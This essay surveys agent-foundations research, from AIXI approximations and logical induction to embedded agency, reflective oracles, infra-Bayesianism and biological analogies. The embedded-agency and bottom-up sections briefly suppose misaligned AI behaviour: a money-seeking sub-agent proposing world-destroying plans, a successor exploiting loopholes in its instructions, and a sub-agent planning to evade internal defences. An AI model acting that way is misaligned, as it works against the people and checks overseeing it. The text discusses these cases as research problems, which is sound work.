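The first practical approximation of AIXI, usually known as MC-AIXI-CTW, is not universal. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (2009) replaced both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts, the average over all programs and the search through all futures.

For learning, they used *context-tree weighting*, a method from data compression. The agent writes its whole history as a string of bits, and each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from some of the most recent ones. The simplest tree uses no earlier bits and treats every bit as a toss of the same biased coin. A slightly larger tree uses one coin after a 0 and another after a 1, and either branch can split again according to the bit before that. There are 2 possible trees that use at most the last bit, 5 that use at most the last two, 26 for three, 677 for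 four and 458,330 for five. Veness and colleagues set this limit between 32 and 96 bits.

Nobody could list that many trees, but there is a way to average over all of them exactly. Let $s$ be a context, meaning some particular run of recent bits. Let $\hat P_s$ be the probability that a single coin, with its bias estimated from the data, gives to all the bits that have followed $s$. The weighted probability is

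$$P_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat P_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}.$$

The first half covers the trees that stop at $s$, and the second covers those that look one bit further back. At the maximum depth, $P_s$ is $\hat P_s$. Expanding the formula from the top produces a term for every tree, and larger trees generally get less weight, much as longer programs do in the universal prior. A new bit changes the probabilities only for the contexts it follows, so the work per bit grows linearly with the depth. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore does exact Bayesian learning, but over a far smaller set of hypotheses than AIXI's.

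For planning, Veness and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*. The agent samples possible futures from its model, records the average reward that followed each action, and spends more of its samples on the actions that look promising. In noughts and crosses, with 9 actions and $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible observations, a naive calculation of AIXI's nested sums and maximums nine cycles ahead would involve at least

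$$(9 \times 19{,}683)^9 = 3^{99} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{47}$$

futures. Veness and colleagues got near-optimal play from 2,500 samples per move.

They tested the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. The table gives the experience and search time it needed to perform near-optimally on five of them. They ran the tests on a workstation with two four-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory.

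| Game | Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | Find the rewarded corner when every observation is the same | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | Choose between two doors, one hiding gold and one a tiger, after listening for a clue that is right 85% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
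| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | Play a three-card poker game against an opponent using an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The agent matched or beat two earlier general-purpose learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where Veness and colleagues could compare them. Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner, which tries each possible first action and then continues at random. This made almost no difference on most of the problems. The clear exception was a harder version of Tiger, in which the agent has to listen while sitting down and then stand up before opening a door. Its average reward per cycle on that problem fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Veness and colleagues suspected that most of their test problems required an accurate model but little planning, so good scores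 on them are only weak evidence that the agent preserved the planning half of AIXI.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only nearby walls and the ghosts and food in its line of sight, and can smell food a few squares away. The game has about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its results were still improving with more experience and more search.

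The remaining guarantee is much narrower than AIXI's. A sufficiently long-lived agent of this general design gets an average reward close to the best possible in environments that depend on only a fixed number of recent cycles, follow unchanging rules and allow recovery from any mistake. Veness and colleagues say that their argument for extending this to the program they ran isn't completely rigorous. The agent also doesn't explore without being told to, as AIXI does. An action that pays off only by improving later choices looks worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead to reach those choices. MC-AIXI-CTW planned between 2 and 12 cycles ahead, so its designers had to add random exploratory moves.

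"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" called it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. The result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that replacing the parts of AIXI's formula one at a time could produce a working program that was competitive on the small problems of its day.

### Later approximations

More than a decade later, *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) still described MC-AIXI-CTW as the most direct approximation so far, and treated whether a good practical one exists as an open question. The new agent kept the Monte Carlo search and used a generalised form of context-tree weighting. Its designers described features of the history in a formal logic, which let them supply background knowledge and refer to more than the last few bits. An algorithm selected the features worth keeping, and the trees learned from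 sequences of states simplified to those features instead of from the raw history. The designers demonstrated the agent on controlling an epidemic spreading through a contact network. This is a more realistic task than Kuhn poker, but people's choice of logical language now partly takes over the role of AIXI's universal prior.

Other researchers have tried to remove the planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own behaviour as well as its environment. It estimates the reward that would follow each action if it then behaved as it predicts it will, whereas AIXI searches for the best sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimated reward and updates its model of its own behaviour.

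*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) also removes the model of the environment. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward over the next $H$ cycles for each action it could take now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks one at random. It can't check a prediction until $H$ cycles have passed, so it keeps at least $H$ separate predictors and uses them in rotation.

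Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible from its current situation. AIXI lacks this guarantee, and Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent can have it for $\varepsilon$ below ¼. AIQI gets it by exploring forever but, like BayesExp, it risks exploring its way into a trap. Kim and Lee also add random exploration to Self-AIXI and prove a similar result for it, replacing an earlier proof that relied on unjustified assumptions.

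The theorem assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. This is hard to satisfy because those rewards depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Their guarantee therefore covers an idealised AIQI, not the version they ran.

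Kim and Lee compared that version, which uses context-tree weighting, with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. AIQI did better for the same computing time because it doesn't search before each move. Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW only 40 samples per move on the grid to keep the running time manageable, and they note that MC-AIXI-CTW can still reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. So AIQI is a faster approximation, but all three games come from the original tests, and the comparison is no evidence that AIQI can handle harder problems.

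Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can also fail to learn good behaviour from someone else's history, even where AIXI would succeed. Their proof uses an example similar to this one. Suppose a perfect sequence of moves in a game earns 1, while a different first move always earns 0.2. AIQI learns entirely from the records of another player, who completes the sequence only 10% of the time after starting it correctly and otherwise gets 0. AIQI learns that the correct first move was worth 0.1 to this player, so it prefers the other one. An agent with a model of the game could work out how to finish the sequence itself. Wyeth's suggestion of training AIXI on a long record of interactions would therefore not carry over safely to AIQI.

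### Uncertainty about mathematics

All these agents search less than AIXI does, but AIXI has another unlimited power. It is never uncertain about the result of a calculation. Ordinary probability theory requires this certainty. If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(B)$ must be at least as high as $P(A)$, so anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. In the encryption example, the published number determines the last digit of its smaller prime factor, but someone who has seen the number and not yet found the factor would be sensible to give several digits some probability.

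A limited reasoner can't obey all the laws of probability, because checking that its beliefs obey them takes computation. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes this point and treats bounded rationality as an unsolved problem. The top-down strategy needs a different standard that beliefs can meet before the calculations are finished.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, models a reasoner as a market. On each day $n$, the market sets prices between 0 and 1 dollar for shares in mathematical sentences, and a share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true. The price of a share is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A *deductive process*, such as a theorem prover, slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices so far. A trader is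 *efficiently computable* if the time it needs to choose its trades on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. If no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* and is called a *logical inductor*.

Suppose a slow program prints only even numbers, and the market keeps pricing the sentences "the $n$th output is even" at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem prover to settle the sentence, collect the dollar and repeat. It would make 50 cents each time, forever, and never risk more than 50 cents. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so its prices for new sentences of this type must eventually be close to 1 dollar, even when a proof is a long way off. *A Formal Approach to the Problem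 of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that if some polynomial-time method can identify a pattern in logic, a trader can use that method to make money until the prices reflect the pattern.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. In a simple case, the market has one sentence and one trader, whose demand changes continuously with the price. If the trader would still buy at 1 dollar or still sell at 0, the market sets that price, and the trade can't make a profit. Otherwise demand must reach zero at some price in between, and the market sets the price there. In each case the trader gains nothing that day, whether the sentence turns out to be true or false.

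The full algorithm applies this to many sentences and a growing list of traders. It gives each trader a limited budget, merges their orders into one and looks for prices at which the merged order can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by brute force. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are $101^{20}$, or about $10^{40}$, combinations to try, so nobody could use the procedure to form beliefs about anything interesting.

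Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so a logical inductor's prices can be absurd for any finite number of days and still satisfy the criterion. *ARCHES* notes that the theory puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a particular task will need, which someone with a fixed machine and limited time would want to know. Logical induction makes real progress on the meaning of bounded rationality by describing what a good limited reasoner's beliefs look like in the long run, but so far it offers little help in building such a reasoner.

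### From belief to choice

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act on them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extend a similar approach to decisions. They also want to avoid a contradiction that logical omniscience creates when the agent's surroundings can contain a description of the agent. In a game, for example, the other players may predict the agent's choice and respond to it, in which case the agent can't consistently treat that choice as something it has already calculated.

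In their theory, an agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A hypothesis might recommend betting that a certain digit of π is odd and promise an average of 80 cents per bet. The agent doesn't have to work out whether this is right. Roughly, it is rational if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that deliver the high rewards they promise. If the bets return only 50 cents on average, the agent can stop relying on that hypothesis, though it must still test it occasionally.

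This standard evaluates an agent's choices by their results and doesn't require its beliefs to be coherent. It also requires the agent to keep experimenting forever, which is reasonable for small bets but much less so when testing a hypothesis means doing something irreversible.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem* about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they play against one another. In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes, often including cooperation, can be stable when players meet repeatedly. Two agents can therefore both satisfy bounded inductive rationality and still behave quite differently, depending on whom they have played against and what they have learned to expect.

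## Placing the ideal agent inside its world

MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play a simplified Pac-Man on a workstation, but nothing in its model of the world represented that workstation. Someone could have unplugged the machine mid-game, and none of the agent's hypotheses allowed for that. So an agent can be computable, and even run, without being an embedded agent.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy plays real life. She is smaller than her world and made of the same pieces, and her choices are part of what happens in it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*,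 and AIXI is their main example.

AIXI stands outside its environment, since nothing that happens there can change how it computes its next action. It is also larger than its environment, because it weighs every computable environment at once. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so it never considers a world that contains itself or another agent like it. Limiting the computation doesn't solve this last problem. An agent that simulates every program that runs for up to 1,000 steps needs more than 1,000 steps to do it, so it isn't one of the programs it simulates.

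### Four problems of embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems, though they regard them as different sides of a single problem. The first is decision theory, which becomes difficult when an agent knows enough about itself to know what it will do. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. If it is already certain it will take the ten, it assigns probability 0 to taking the five, so it would have to divide by 0 to calculate the expected utility of taking the five.

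An agent that reasons by formal proof can even end up taking the five. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The agent looks for a proof of $S$, takes the five if it finds one, and takes the ten otherwise.

1. Suppose a proof of $S$ exists. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of $S$ is then true. So is the second half, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent didn't take the ten.
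3. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true. The agent's own logic can prove this much.
4. Löb's theorem says that a logical system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. A proof of $S$ therefore does exist, and the agent takes the five.

More thought doesn't help. Experience doesn't either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never learns what it is worth. Some uncertainty about its own behaviour may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other things would go wrong. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action does give it realistic evidence, provided it plays similar games often enough.

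Embedded world-models are the second problem. An agent smaller than its world can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it, so realisability fails. Suppose a Bayesian agent has only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5. Once heads are ten ahead of tails, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the agent is 98% sure of something false. The lead keeps drifting back and forth, so the agent will later be just as sure of the other hypothesis, and it will keep switching between them forever. Its predictions still lose only a bounded amount compared with those of its better hypothesis. But as *Embedded Agency* points out, the existing results that AIXI *acts* well all assume realisability.

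In robust delegation, an agent builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. A household robot designing its replacement, for example, decides what goes into it, but the replacement will understand the robot's instructions, and the ways around them, better than the robot does. The robot might ask for proofs that the replacement's plans are safe, but Löb's theorem again limits its ability to trust them. If the robot could prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true whenever a logic at least as strong as its own proves it, then it could prove every sentence, including false ones.

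The last problem, subsystem alignment, is about an agent's own parts. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may need money, so it sets up a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent then suggests plans that look profitable but would destroy the world. An agent can also create a sub-agent by accident if it searches a large enough space of possible solutions and some of them are themselves agents.

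### Testing the obvious modification

Researchers commonly said that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, but mostly without proof. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to provide some proofs in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world, which they call *joint AIXI*. Its programs print the whole history of actions and percepts, while AIXI's print only percepts, so joint AIXI also predicts its own behaviour.

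This makes the agent's actions evidence about the world. Suppose the agent chooses between actions A and B, and has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it takes A 90% of the time and always gets a reward of 1. Under the second, it takes A 10% of the time and always gets 0. The action makes no difference to the reward under either hypothesis, so AIXI would value both actions at ½. Joint AIXI values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, because the first hypothesis has probability 0.9 given that it takes A and 0.1 given that it takes B. Ranking actions by what they would be evidence for is called *evidential decision theory*, whereas *causal decision theory* ranks them only by what they would cause.

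Joint AIXI is still harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter found almost no useful guarantees about these actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

Their negative result is for nearly the simplest possible environment, in which the reward copies the action, so action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. They apply an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards 0. This can't happen to ordinary AIXI, because the program that copies the action is never wrong. If AIXI gives that program a weight of, say, 1/1000, it always gives the correct run a probability of at least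 1/1000.

Joint AIXI's predictions become reliable in every deterministic environment it considers, even when an adversary picks the actions, if it rescales its probabilities for the next symbol at every step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. For example, it might give 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, leaving 0.2 for no symbol. Dividing the first two by their total, 0.8, turns them into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

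The widely expected failure of joint AIXI has been proved only for uncomputable action sequences, which it might never produce if left to choose its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorems are about prediction, and none of them covers an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer.

Wyeth and Hutter favour a repair called reflective AIXI, which they think may be underrated. They are less keen on a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This proposal seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

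### Reflective oracles

Reflective AIXI relies on a *reflective oracle*, the hypothetical device behind the guarantees for AIQI. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced it with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly either, because if the first player is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first should have chosen tails.

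The oracle takes a program $M$ and a probability $p$ as input. $M$ outputs 0 or 1 and may consult the oracle itself. The oracle returns 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and 0 if that probability is less than $p$. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either, at random.

This last rule prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, whether 1 or 0, the program would always output the opposite and the oracle would be wrong. But if the oracle returns 1 with probability ½, the program also outputs 1 with probability ½, which is exactly the case where the oracle is allowed to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

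An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

If $u(1)=0.8$ and $u(0)=0.5$, this comes to 0.65, which is above ½, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes action 1. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is ½ and the oracle may return either 0 or 1. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent outcome is that both players choose heads half the time.

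This is a *Nash equilibrium* of the game, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents built like this always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Game theorists usually have to list the players as special objects, but here another player is a part of the environment that consults the oracle.

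The construction leaves out one of the hardest parts of embedded agency. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program that gives the consequences of each action it might take, but finding such a program is the whole difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

### The grain of truth problem

The problem is harder when players have to learn about each other instead of starting with each other's source code. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others are really doing. This condition, which they called a *grain of truth*, is realisability applied to other players, and it is surprisingly hard to satisfy.

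*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect in every later round. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so the players can be right about each other. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is a strategy they haven't considered. Adding that strategy to the ones they consider doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore their best reply, which may be missing too.

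Leike and colleagues found a large class of strategies that avoids this regress: everything a program can do with the help of a reflective oracle. The class includes all computable strategies and the best replies of Bayesian players whose beliefs range over the class. Leike and colleagues also showed that one such oracle is limit computable. Their procedure assigns rough probabilities to the oracle's first few answers and checks in finite time whether these are consistent so far. It then adds more questions and more precision, backtracking whenever it finds no consistent way to continue, and each answer eventually converges.

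A dogmatic prior can still keep players from reaching an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Suppose one player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails while the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every time by playing the opposite of the pattern. But if it is convinced that any departure from heads will lead to zero reward forever, it will never try. Leike and colleagues avoid this by having the players use Thompson sampling, which makes them explore enough to converge.

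Because the earlier work emphasised unknown games, it did not properly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which Leike and Taylor also co-wrote, acknowledges this gap and supplies the missing proof. It also explains why earlier impossibility theorems don't apply. One of these theorems requires every randomising strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart whose moves the randomising strategy always has a reasonable chance of making. The oracle's class contains strategies with no such counterpart.

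Wyeth and colleagues' main reservation is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. They find this assumption hard to justify for people, and suggest only tentatively that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might come close to meeting it. The assumption is more plausible for an agent predicting itself.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent that predicts its own actions has to decide how to treat other agents that resemble it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, most of them at Google, develops a theory of this problem in which each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent itself. Like joint AIXI, these agents predict actions and percepts together and treat their own choices as evidence.

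Suppose two copies of an AI play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In standard game theory, each copy should defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. But let $q$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting has an expected payoff of $q + 5(1-q)$, so the agent prefers to cooperate when $q$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71, and for exact copies $q$ is well above this threshold.

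Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses already leads to such reasoning. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two copies of it takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The universal prior therefore gives far more weight to a universe with two copies. They prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

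Meulemans and colleagues also define new kinds of equilibrium that take similarity into account. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does the best it can given its own beliefs about a universe that includes itself. Their agents converge to approximately this equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

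This goes beyond joint AIXI because the agents' hypotheses now include their own behaviour, which they don't have to treat as adversarial. But a subjective equilibrium only requires agents to act well given their own beliefs, and they reach one based on their real similarities only under further conditions. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory will also reject inferring "I should cooperate" from "my copy will probably do the same", because neither player's choice affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is the rational kind for embedded agents, but philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

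### Judging a policy by its worst case

All of these repairs work by enlarging the set of hypotheses until the truth is in it. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's framework, accepts that the full truth won't be there. It distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, for which an agent has sensible probabilities, from *Knightian uncertainty*, for which it doesn't. A hypothesis becomes a set of probability distributions, and the value of a policy is its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. If $\Psi$ is the set and $f$ is the reward under some policy, that value is

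$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

where inf means the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no lowest. The agent chooses the policy for which this number is highest.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to cover its crops. Uncovered crops earn 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while covered crops earn 0.5 either way. The agent's hypothesis contains two distributions. The probability of a dry day is 0.3 in the wet one and 0.8 in the dry one.

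| | Wet distribution | Dry distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave uncovered | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Cover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The infra-Bayesian agent covers its crops. A Bayesian who gave each distribution a probability of ½ would leave them uncovered and expect 0.55.

Learning from observations is less straightforward. Suppose someone first tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent faces the choice above. On tails it has nothing to decide, and receives 1 if the wet distribution is the true one and 0 if the dry one is. Before the toss, its plans for heads have these values:

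| Plan for heads | Wet distribution | Dry distribution | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave uncovered | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cover | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best plan is now to leave the crops uncovered, because what the agent would get on tails already protects it against wet weather. But if the coin lands heads and the agent then ignores tails, it faces the same choice as in the first table and covers the crops, abandoning its plan even though it has learned nothing unexpected.

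Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping a record of what the agent would have received in the cases it has ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version in which each member of the set consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and gives a policy the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. After heads, both scales are 0.5, and the offset is 0.5 for the wet distribution and 0 for the dry one. These numbers reproduce the second table, so the agent sticks to its plan. A final rescaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If every hypothesis contains just one distribution, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

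A set helps an embedded agent because it can be correct without being detailed. "A dry day has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8" may be true even if the weather depends on many things the agent could never model. The guarantee still requires the set to include the real distribution, so the framework weakens the realisability assumption but doesn't remove it. A set can also be too broad. If it includes a world where every policy earns 0, then every policy has a worst case of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

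In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) shows that such agents can learn. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, and gets a reward each time. Normally each arm has one fixed reward distribution that the agent must discover. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown *set* of distributions and lets an adversary pick from the set in every round. The agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the reward that the best arm guarantees. Kosoy gives an algorithm for certain classes of hypotheses with a linear structure and proves an upper limit on its regret.

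Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learners. This is not very surprising, since the agent is designed to do well in the worst case. The more useful finding is that the mathematics can be implemented at all.

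They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box containing \$1,000. A good predictor has put \$1 million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the opaque box, which is the better policy when the predictor responds to the agent's policy.

### Whether the programme stalled

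The claim that the top-down programme stalled originated with MIRI's change of course in 2020, but this is weak evidence because MIRI abandoned a different project. A more serious objection is that building an agent from theory takes too long.

The dates support that complaint, and nobody is going to build an advanced AI this way soon. Nine years passed between the first solution to the grain of truth problem and a correct proof of the version that Kalai and Lehrer had posed. Kosoy and Appel published the basic ideas of infra-Bayesianism in 2020, and six years later its first working agent was solving problems small enough to write out in a few lines. AIQI, also from 2026, played three small games from 2009.

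The theory itself still seems to be advancing, though. In 2025 alone, researchers tested a long-repeated assumption about joint AIXI, repaired the grain of truth proof and produced a general account of agents that predict themselves. Theoretical progress like this is what matters to someone like Wyeth, who wants a model of a very capable agent and doesn't expect to run the model.

Nearly all of this progress concerns embedded world-models and the part of decision theory that deals with other agents. The agents still have fixed channels for actions and percepts, which nobody derives from the physics of their world. Robust delegation and subsystem alignment have advanced much less. Even for reflective AIXI, their preferred repair, Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement, because it already has unlimited computation. An agent that can't become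 smarter doesn't need a smarter successor, so the model offers little help with the problem that matters most to people worried about AI systems building other AI systems.

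## The case for starting from natural systems

A theorist who starts from a bacterium has to identify any inputs, outputs or goals it has and explain how they arose. Supporters of the bottom-up strategy consider this an advantage. AIXI's definition includes its boundary and reward, so studying AIXI cannot show where boundaries and goals come from. The designer of AIXItl also chooses its limits, whereas a bacterium's limits come from its size, energy supply and molecular noise, which biologists can measure.

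*“Bottom-up” agent foundations* gives two more reasons for studying real systems. Such systems are direct examples of the real-world optimisation pressure that worries safety researchers, and they offer plenty of data for testing ideas. Theorists can settle a claim about AIXI only by proof, which can take years, whereas laboratory experiments can refute a mistaken claim about a bacterium. Experiments recently refuted one that biophysicists had accepted for nearly fifty years.

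The commenter who coined "amoeba-first" also argued that physics seems to be the one part of the world that follows mathematical laws cleanly, so a concept of agency that starts there has a better chance of holding for arbitrarily powerful minds. A superintelligence will consist of matter and use energy even if it doesn't maximise expected reward. This seems right, but the same laws apply equally to a rock, so a theorist still needs a way to tell which physical systems are agents.

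Organisms have also solved problems that remain open in theory. One is what Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, and any one that starts dividing freely can kill the rest. The body has several defences against this. All its cells descend from one fertilised egg, so they share nearly all their genes and have little to gain by competing. Most can divide only a limited number of times. Some proteins stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or make it destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of the damaged cells that survive. Elephants have about twenty copies of the gene for one of these proteins, p53, while people have one. This may help explain why elephants seldom die of cancer despite having far more cells.

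An AI designer could learn something from these defences, but they work against cells that cannot plan. A tumour gets past them by mutation and selection, whereas a sub-agent inside an advanced AI might plan how to evade them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Cognitive scientists had a similar argument long before anyone worked on agent foundations. In "Why not the whole iguana?" (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that AI researchers were modelling small pieces of human ability, such as playing chess, in isolation from the rest of the mind. He suggested modelling a whole creature instead, one much simpler than a human. The creature could be imaginary, such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars, because the details of a real animal's body could be a distraction.

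The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg invented a series of such creatures in *Vehicles* (1984). One has two light sensors at the front and a motor driving a wheel on each side. If each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side, the wheel nearer a lamp turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. If the wires cross, it turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Onlookers who can't see the wiring will probably call the first version timid and the second aggressive. Braitenberg concluded that inventing a machine that behaves in a certain way is much easier than working out an unknown machine's mechanism by watching it. This is a problem for the bottom-up strategy, because it starts from natural systems such as the amoeba, whose mechanisms have to be worked out.

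Rodney Brooks built robots along these lines at MIT. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he described robots with several layers of control. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer held a central model of the world, because the robot could look again. Brooks also argued from the timing of evolution that sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is comparatively easy to add. Life took about three billion years to produce insects, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old.

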